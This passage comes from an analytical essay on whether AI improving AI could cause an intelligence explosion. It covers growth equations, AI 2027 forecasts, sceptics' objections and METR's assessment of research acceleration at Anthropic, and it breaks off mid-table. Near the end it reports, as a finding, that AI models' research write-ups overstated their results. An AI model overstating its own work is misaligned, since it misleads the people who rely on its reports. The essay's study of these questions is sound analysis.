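where T is the date of the infinity and k and c are constants. If T is 100 years away, the slope of this curve rises by only 11% in five years, so the curve is almost straight. If T is ten years away, the slope becomes four times as steep in the same period. Data that lie along a straight line therefore push T into the remote future and single out no date. A series that bends upwards gives a definite T, and the computer will print it to as many decimal places as anyone wants. Those decimals reflect the arithmetic, and the real uncertainty could still be many years.

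Two of the five measures, exam scores and the share of code, can't go to infinity because they can't exceed 100%. The number of papers can't become infinite either, and it depends on fashion and funding as well as on what AI can do. If researchers stopped using the word "emergent", the date would move even if the models stayed the same. Pedersen knew this, and he concludes that machines are improving steadily while people's reaction to them accelerates. He opens the essay with a joke that the singularity is "just humans freaking out". Readers who see the date without the essay could mistake it for a measurement.

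The Rome-based company Translated made a more serious forecast in 2022, using much better data. It measured Time to Edit, the average time professional translators take to check and correct each word of a machine translation. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* reports that the data came from the 136,000 highest-performing freelancers on the company's editing tool. The average fell from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to 2 seconds, in what the company called a surprisingly linear trend. The Next Web (2023) reported that the average would reach 1 second in around five years. Editing a machine's work would then be as quick as editing a top professional's, which the company called the singularity in translation.

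The arithmetic is right. A fall of 1.5 seconds in seven years is 0.21 seconds a year, so the remaining one-second fall would take a little under five years. But the same line reaches zero after about nine years, and the time can't be negative, so the decline has to slow at some point. If the time instead fell by a constant percentage each year, it would take nearly nine years to reach 1 second. Halfway through the seven years of data, the two curves are only a tenth of a second apart. Logrus Global's *The path to signularity is not linear* objected to the straight line for a similar reason, arguing that each further improvement in translation would be harder than the last.

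The link between editing time and a singularity is even weaker. In Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, argues that language is the most natural thing for people and among the hardest for machines. Futurism describes the company as arguing that a machine that translates as well as people do might count as having general intelligence, and remarks that this argument rests mainly on one number. But a program could translate perfectly and still be unable to design a better program, which Good's intelligence explosion requires. Editing time can also fall because translators get better software or easier texts. More measurements would make the slope of the line more precise but would not justify calling its end point a singularity.

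## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Extending the trends in computing and test scores in a straight line assumes that research will go on much as before. Some forecasters expect progress to speed up, because AI systems already do part of the research that improves AI, and better systems will do more of it. In 2020, Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report estimated that in the 2050s developers would have the computing power that human-level AI might need. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, in 2023 Tom Davidson added a term for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

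This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement. METR (2026) avoids the phrase in its modelling because some writers use it for any feedback and others only for feedback strong enough to cause runaway growth. Some feedback clearly exists already, but whether it can cause runaway growth depends on two numbers that nobody has measured well.

### The feedback equation

Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies:

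dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers speed up discovery. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling it multiplies the rate by only 1.4, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder discoveries get as the technology advances. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives a growth rate of δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and L stays constant, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%.

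Human research has kept up its pace by hiring more people. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the step that closes the loop. If AI systems do all the research, the effort equals the computing power available to run them, C, multiplied by their efficiency:

L = C · A

When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives

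growth rate = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

This is the hyperbolic law from the studies of population and output, with B equal to λ − β. If λ is larger than β, each gain in efficiency adds more research effort than the next discovery needs, and growth keeps accelerating. If β is larger, growth slows. The table shows A in three cases. In each, A starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% a year (continuously compounded, a 2.7-fold annual gain), and computing power is fixed.

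| After | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 21 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| 3 years | 2,150 | 20 | 8.5 |
| 4 years | infinite since year 3.3 | 55 | 14 |

After one year, efficiency is 3.3 in the runaway case and 2.4 in the slowing one, a difference well within the error of any current measurement. In the third year, efficiency in the runaway case grows a hundredfold.

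Feedback too weak to cause runaway growth can still speed up progress a great deal. If computing power also grows, growth in the slowing case settles at a constant rate, and the feedback makes that rate 1/(1 − λ/β) times what it would be if research effort grew only as fast as computing power. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.8, progress is permanently 2.7 times as fast but never reaches infinity.

The equation also describes AI researchers whose number grows while their ability stays constant, so Forethought calls the result an efficiency explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound. AI systems could do research that makes them more intelligent, but there is no agreed unit for expressing that gain in a formula.

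### Estimating the returns to research

Whether growth in AI runs away depends only on whether the ratio of λ to β is above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls this ratio r. In its model, returns also shrink as software approaches the best possible efficiency, so the burst of growth eventually ends even if the ratio is high.

Past research gives the ratio by a short argument. If a technology has improved at a constant rate, L^λ must have risen exactly as fast as A^β. Over the same period, then,

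λ/β = doublings of the technology / doublings of research effort

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the research effort behind Moore's law rose about 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014, or 4.2 doublings. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times, a ratio of about 5 doublings for each doubling of research effort. For the US economy as a whole, their estimates imply a ratio of only about a third.

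The figures for AI are less certain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists and METR researchers, uses a 700-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2019 and 2026. This equals 9.5 doublings in seven years, or about 2.5-fold growth a year. Estimates covered earlier range from Whitfill's corrected doubling time of six years to Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold growth a year. Research effort is just as hard to measure. Staff numbers suggest slower growth than the computing power staff use, which has risen about fourfold a year at some companies. The table shows the ratio that each combination implies.

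| Efficiency gain per year | Effort doubles each year | Effort quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12-fold | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 1.7 |

These ratios differ by a factor of 40, and they lie on both sides of 1. In the middle row, whether the ratio exceeds 1 depends entirely on what counts as effort. The method also attributes to researchers any efficiency gain that came from using more computing, which would make the ratio too high.

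Estimating λ alone is harder still, because it requires comparing larger and smaller research efforts at the same level of technology. Most published models assume a value. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reports that in an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which makes λ equal to 1. In a 2026 model by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour multiplies the rate of improvement by 2.6, which makes λ about 1.4. A value above 1 means that researchers make one another more productive, whereas Jones's model assumes that they make one another less productive.

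*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that, based on past estimates, better software does not sustain acceleration unless other feedback loops add to the research effort. METR, two of whose researchers worked on the paper, describes the calibration as very loose. METR is least certain about how much an increase in a model's capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress, and everything else depends on that link.

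### A limited supply of computing

AI researchers need chips for testing ideas as well as for running themselves. A standard way to include this is to split research effort into thinking and experiments:

effort = (AI labour)^α · (computing for experiments)^(1−α)

If the supply of computing for experiments is fixed, only the first part grows with A, and growth runs away only if α · λ is larger than β. The runaway case in the first table had λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5. If α is 0.5, then α · λ is 0.4, which is less than β, so growth no longer runs away.

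Nobody knows α, and the formula may overstate how much AI speeds up research, because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. Suppose a project takes 90 days of thinking and coding and 10 days of waiting for results. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project takes 19 days instead of 100. Even if that work took no time, the project would still take 10 days. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a similar result by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In their model, automating invention leads to runaway growth only if the automation is complete. If the remaining human parts are important enough, growth stays steady.

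A good reply is that more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more experiments. If the number of useful experiments rises in proportion to A, then α drops out and the condition is λ > β again. But this works only if small experiments show which ideas will succeed in large models, so the dispute over computing depends largely on how well they do so. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage was modest in small training runs and grew with scale, which suggests that researchers without enough computing for large experiments will miss or underrate some of the best ideas.

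Data could be a bottleneck too. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that AI can write its own mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers pass a check, and train on them. Fields without an easy way to check answers can't produce training data this way. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will grow as more agents and computing bring more repetition and waste. In the equation, that would mean λ falls as L rises. METR considered whether shortages of data, computing or experiments might make an acceleration fizzle out, and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

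### How long each round takes

The feedback equation treats improvement as continuous, but someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next one. Forethought shows that this delay, which it calls the generation time, determines whether a singularity is possible even in theory. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains are.

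Suppose that capability doubles in each round and that the first round takes six months. If every round takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into five years. If the rounds instead shorten only until they take one month, growth settles into an ordinary exponential of one doubling a month, or about 4,000-fold a year.

Some loops can take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the program that manages its own work, but this improves only a small part of the whole. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades. Forethought therefore expects the growth rate to rise only while machines take over from people. Growth would then continue as a faster exponential before levelling off. A tenfold speed-up would still bring a decade of progress every year, without a mathematical singularity.

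### What AI 2027 assumed

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, put dates on such feedback in its scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows in the same year. The team's own forecasts were later than 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, says that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. Other members' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

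One of the models behind it extrapolated METR's time horizons to the length at which AI could replace human programmers. It gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. One reason was that going from one-year to two-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Another was that an AI that outperformed people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

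In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic examined the code and found that on this curve, the starting horizon hardly affected the date. This is because, if the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 50 months in total, wherever the curve starts. The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours).

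| Starting horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant five-month doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 months | 65 months |
| 15 seconds | 43 months | 94 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 50 months | 244 months |

An AI that could work for only 15 nanoseconds would thus reach a working year just 13 months later than one that could work for 15 minutes. The forecast depends mostly on the 10%, which the authors chose, and very little on what AI can do today. METR's data did not support the 10% either, since a hyperbola fitted them much worse than an exponential did. The critic also found places where the description of the model did not match the code. Eli Lifland, who led the modelling, accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to revise the description, but he disagreed with the critic about method.

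Forethought raises a different problem with forecasts of this kind. A time horizon is similar to the average time a machine runs between failures. It could become infinite when AI does every task in the set with perfect reliability, even if other abilities, such as learning from experience, had not improved at all.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly, and the milestones in the table differ. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human programmers, and a superhuman AI researcher is one it would keep even if that meant dismissing its whole research staff.

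| Published | Forecast | Input that changed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 | New model, with limits on the growth of computing |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster doubling of horizons, shorter horizon required |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Speed-up of programmers and revenue replace horizons |
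| November 2026 | All authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Estimated speed-up of research at Anthropic |

The December dates are the model's typical values. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a commentary in the Japanese trade press, 一色 (2026) attributes the delay to physical limits that the old model had neglected, such as electricity, chip supply and data-centre construction time. Kokotajlo's personal forecast at the time was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

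Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, AI would advance from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. In a post on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, a critic objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, drives the feedback, and the forecasters' own estimate of it was only 17% of the prediction. A commenter who appeared to be one of the forecasters pointed out that the leading AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario.

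The April forecast moved because two inputs changed. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and cut the horizon required of an automated coder from three years to one. On a plain exponential that starts from a one-hour horizon, reaching the required horizon takes 69 months with the old inputs and about 47 with the new ones. About 16 of the 22 months saved come from the faster doubling, which is based on measurements, and the rest come from the shorter requirement, which is a judgement.

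By August the group was unsure whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the reliance on time horizons a huge weakness. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Specifically, they extrapolate uplift minus one. If uplift is 1.5 and uplift minus one doubles every six months, it grows from 0.5 to 4 in 18 months, for an uplift of 5. This method still requires choosing the uplift that marks an automated coder, and choosing 9 instead of 5 would add six months.

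In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up of progress due to AI, five months ahead of the original AI 2027 scenario. It then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

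| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extension of self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

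The full model gives the earliest date, which is also the hardest to trust. Less than three months before, even the fastest version of that model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues kept the few simulated histories that matched this speed-up and discarded the rest. But a result so unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong, in which case the remaining runs deserve little confidence. The group looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to show only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later.

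The agreement among the simpler methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on recent figures from the same company. METR's estimate also has a wide range, as METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which METR says is a guess, its contribution would be between 1.2-fold and 2.6-fold. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports complaints that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public version and that the company's spending on computing had grown even faster than its models' capabilities.

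The overall forecast, a judgement informed by all the methods, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Zvi thinks the move to earlier dates was right, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not justified their central assumption, that general intelligence will accelerate for a sustained period. Such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence, he says, and he thinks the evidence mostly points the other way. Good ideas get harder to find, as shown by the 18-fold rise in the effort needed to sustain Moore's law. A process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part. Chips and energy run into physical limits. Ability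 also seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it, since exponentially more computing has brought only a linear rise in chess programs' ratings.

He then examines the positive case made by philosophers such as David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. He thinks it largely assumes the point in dispute, that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design the next system.

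A runaway is possible even if ideas get harder to find. Harder ideas mean that β is above zero, which the feedback equation already assumes, and a runaway requires only that λ be larger than β. In the case of Moore's law, an 18-fold rise in research effort produced about 21 doublings of chip performance, which implies a ratio of λ to β of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If AI could have supplied all the research effort, and if that effort had grown in proportion to chip performance, chip performance would have run away, at least until it met a physical limit.

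The argument from chess ratings depends on the choice of scale, as does the shape of the line on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forethought points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so a straight-line rise in ratings is an exponential rise in strength. Chess therefore can't show that intelligence lags behind resources, and defenders can't use it to show exponential growth either. However, taking logarithms doesn't create or remove a true singularity, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

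Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits hold up better. They match the effects of scarce computing and long training runs in the models above, and nobody has shown that AI can get around them. He is also right that anyone who claims a runaway will happen bears the burden of proof. METR claims only that it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and Thorstad's arguments don't refute that.

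### Naam's calculation of the feedback

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI will one day do AI research on its own. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 essay for the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, he concludes that on the best current data, the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects very fast progress but no sudden leap to superintelligence soon, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

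By Naam's figure, today's loop has a strength of between 0.1 and 0.2, and it would need a strength of 1 to sustain itself. A gain in one round therefore produces a further gain 10–20% as large in the next round, and one 1–4% as large as the original in the round after. Together, all the later rounds add only 11–25% to the original gain.

Part of Naam's evidence is that OpenAI's systems could complete only short research tasks without help. He also cites the company's report that its researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Expressed as a power law, that is an exponent of about 0.1, which means doubling the output would take roughly 1,000 times the input. In his follow-up essay, Naam argues that running many AI agents in parallel brings similarly poor returns on hard problems. The available tests suggest that each tenfold increase in the number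 of agents adds the same gain as the last, or a smaller one. Such logarithmic returns can't sustain a loop of AI improving AI if every doubling of efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research.

Naam considers the most famous counterexample, in which about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem, in 88 hours. He replies that the number of agents doesn't show how much each additional one contributed. That is fair, but the same gap in the evidence weakens his own case, because nobody has published how a run with 100 agents would have done.

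The experiment count is also a doubtful measure of research. If chips were scarce, even a much better AI could hardly have increased the number of experiments, though its ideas would have made them more useful. Naam's exponent may therefore reflect the shortage of computing more than the value of extra thought. This does little to support forecasts of an explosion, because the same shortage limits how fast AI can improve AI.

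Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* contrasts the sceptics' views with those of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years, because in both fields researchers can check the results and practise many times. An automated researcher working day and night at ten times a person's speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week. Patel argues that measurements of the loop made while AI is still an assistant are a poor guide to how the loop will behave if AI matches the best researchers. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted a model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Like Thorstad's evidence, this makes a runaway less likely but doesn't rule it out.

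Forethought argues more generally that returns measured over a limited range do not determine what happens beyond it, unless the form of the equation is known in advance. A loop that is weak now could become strong later, or the reverse. This counts against using Naam's figure as a long-term forecast, and equally against inferring a runaway from a year of rapid progress.

METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic, published two months after Naam's essay, is well above the 11–25% that his figure allows, but it does not by itself refute him. Adding a large amount of AI labour speeds up research for a while even when λ is smaller than β. The threshold determines whether the speed-up then grows or fades. Finding out which happens will take further measurements at Anthropic, with the effect of its growing supply of chips removed.

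## Observations from inside AI companies

Only the companies that train the leading models have direct records of how much AI speeds up their research. Public benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how much its developers gain from using it, as Anthropic points out in *When AI builds itself*. The forecasts with the shortest timelines now rely on these internal records, which outsiders can hardly check.

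### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed account so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, staff numbers and counts of code, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

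METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on this index before and after October 2025. The table gives METR's results, taken from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and an earlier estimate by Anthropic, reported by Infobae.

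| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 or 3 |

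A figure of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. METR offers two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower than Anthropic's. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The estimate is a ratio, so it depends on the earlier rate as much as on the recent one. The recent trend rises by about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have risen by about 15. If the earlier period was unusually slow and a normal rate would have been 20 points a year, the speed-up would be only 1.45 with the same recent scores. METR lists a slow early period among the reasons its estimate may be too high, along with the index's emphasis on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

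The estimate may also be too low, because the index has sometimes not reflected gains in real use. In a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, also titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi notes that an internal model scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5, about a month of progress. But he describes a big jump on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers.

### A few points on one graph

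The recent trend line is based on a small number of models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three that Anthropic had not released, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date as a public model and differ from it by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress. The user thinks each pair consists of versions of one underlying model. If so, the extra data points add little independent evidence.

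According to the same post, a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the scores well, but a jump alone does not. The choice of fit affects forecasts because a one-off jump adds to the past year's gain but not to the next year's.

After METR's report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. His group named the report as the biggest single influence on its new forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. His forecast could still be right, but its upper end only just reaches the lower end of METR's range.

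Zvi thought the shift was in the right direction but late. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier, and he asked whether forecasters were so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. The forecasters had a reason to wait, because METR had examined the company's data as an outsider and had not expected to find much acceleration. But since one report moved the median by three years, another could move it back just as far.

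### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it considers the interviews and staff surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace. AI helps mostly by assisting human researchers. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

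*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread by a pseudonymous writer, suggests that Anthropic's recent acceleration may come from training models to reason, as OpenAI's did a year earlier, rather than from AI assistance. The leading scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when companies started this kind of training. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. The trend for Anthropic's models did not change until late 2025, when it also became about twice as steep. Each company therefore sped up once, and the frontier as a whole did not double its pace twice. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to AI assistance, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account, finding strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributing it to reasoning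 models.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But if AI is responsible for most of the acceleration now, its contribution must have grown as the original causes faded, while the total speed-up stayed close to twofold. That is possible, because the easy gains from a new training method run out, but it is a more complicated explanation than nostalgebraist's, and METR's evidence for it is mostly secret.

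One year of scores is too little to show whether reasoning training or AI assistance explains the change. If reasoning training explains it, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along the new, steeper line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance explains it, and the assistance improves with each model, the line should get steeper again.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains step by step why doubling overall progress would require a much larger gain for each researcher. She is a researcher at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the secret evidence.

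Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra speed. Let m be the overall speed-up and k the old growth rate of compute divided by the old growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, with both rates measured logarithmically. Then

speed-up of algorithmic progress = m + (m − 1) · k

Researchers also need computing for experiments. If their labour and that computing matter equally, and the computing grows no faster, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic figure. The table uses Epoch AI's central estimates that compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, which make k about 0.7.

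| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.7 times as fast | 2.2 times | 4.8 times |
| 2 times as fast | 2.7 times | 7.3 times |
| 3 times as fast | 4.4 times | 19 times |

Using her own assumptions, Cotra estimates that a doubling requires a four- to ninefold gain. She raises this to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new idea then takes more work. A tenfold gain here means that each researcher gets ten days of work done per calendar day, which is different from having ten times as many researchers.

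She notes that the result agrees surprisingly well with what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. The agreement is also weak evidence, because METR's plausible range for overall progress runs from 2 to 19 times in the last column, and many different poll results would have fit within it.

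The staff figures have risen quickly. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers' median estimate of the gain was twofold with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and their average estimate was fourfold with Mythos. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its sample size, framing and poor calibration. Greenblatt estimated the true gain with Mythos at about 1.6-fold, which would mean staff overstated it by a factor of 2.5. If they still do, the 12-fold figure becomes 4.8-fold. That is exactly the gain the table requires for a 1.7-fold speed-up, but the inputs are so imprecise that the match is a coincidence.

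### What the companies count

Anthropic's other figures measure code and tasks rather than progress. The best known is the share of its code that Claude writes, which The Next Web reported in June 2026 in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September the share was over 90%, according to Infobae's account of an October securities filing. According to the same filing, each engineer contributes more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

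These two numbers are hard to reconcile. If Claude writes 90% of 45 units of code, where one unit is engineers' total output in 2024, then engineers would be writing the other 4.5 units themselves, over four times their 2024 output. If they write no more by hand than they did then, Claude's share must be about 98%. That is compatible with "over 90%", but a rise from 90% to 98% would cut the human share fivefold while the published figure barely changed.

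More code does not necessarily mean faster progress. When code is easy to produce, people ask for scripts, tests and charts that nobody would have bothered to write before, and these are worth less on average than earlier code. Tokenfeed reports that Anthropic itself said an earlier eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the true gain. A survey of 130 employees had suggested a fourfold gain, and the company thought even that was somewhat high.

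Writing code is also only part of a researcher's job. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. If the coding took no time, the researcher would work 1.7 times as fast, however many lines the AI produced. A 45-fold increase in code is about five and a half doublings, so even if METR's whole twofold speed-up came from the additional code, each doubling would have sped up progress by only about 13%.

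A third figure comes closer to measuring research itself. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The company's own models rated the work. Some tasks that Claude led may have been small, and supervisors may have spent hours correcting them. If the 26% took no human time and the other 74% took as long as before, the work would go 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also assists with the tasks that people lead.

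Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, has extended this series and expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and possibly to automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. But two ratings are too few to determine which curve the growth follows. With 1% as the February figure, a straight line through February and August reaches half the work in February 2027 and all of it in February 2028. An S-curve through the same two values reaches half in October 2026 and 92% by February 2027.

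Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment. This is the clearest evidence that a company can automate most of its coding without visibly speeding up.

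Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, sounded less cautious the next month. The News International reported on 29 November that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both accounts can be true. AI may be supplying the extra research effort needed to keep a steady pace as ideas get harder to find, or the newest models may have changed the trend since October. But an executive's explanation for a run of successful releases is weaker evidence than a measured index.

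### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders can't watch Anthropic's researchers at work, but they can give similar tasks to public models. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent one.

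The models' write-ups also overstated their findings. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's 26%, because a model that rates research partly from such write-ups could rate it too highly.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that humans had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and the authors may have been harsh judges of other answers to their own questions. Still, the outcome fits both Epoch AI's trial and METR's finding at Anthropic that AI contributes mainly as an assistant.

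METR has run controlled trials to measure how much AI assistants help. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by about 20%.

METR (2026) reported on a later trial with newer tools.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
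|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
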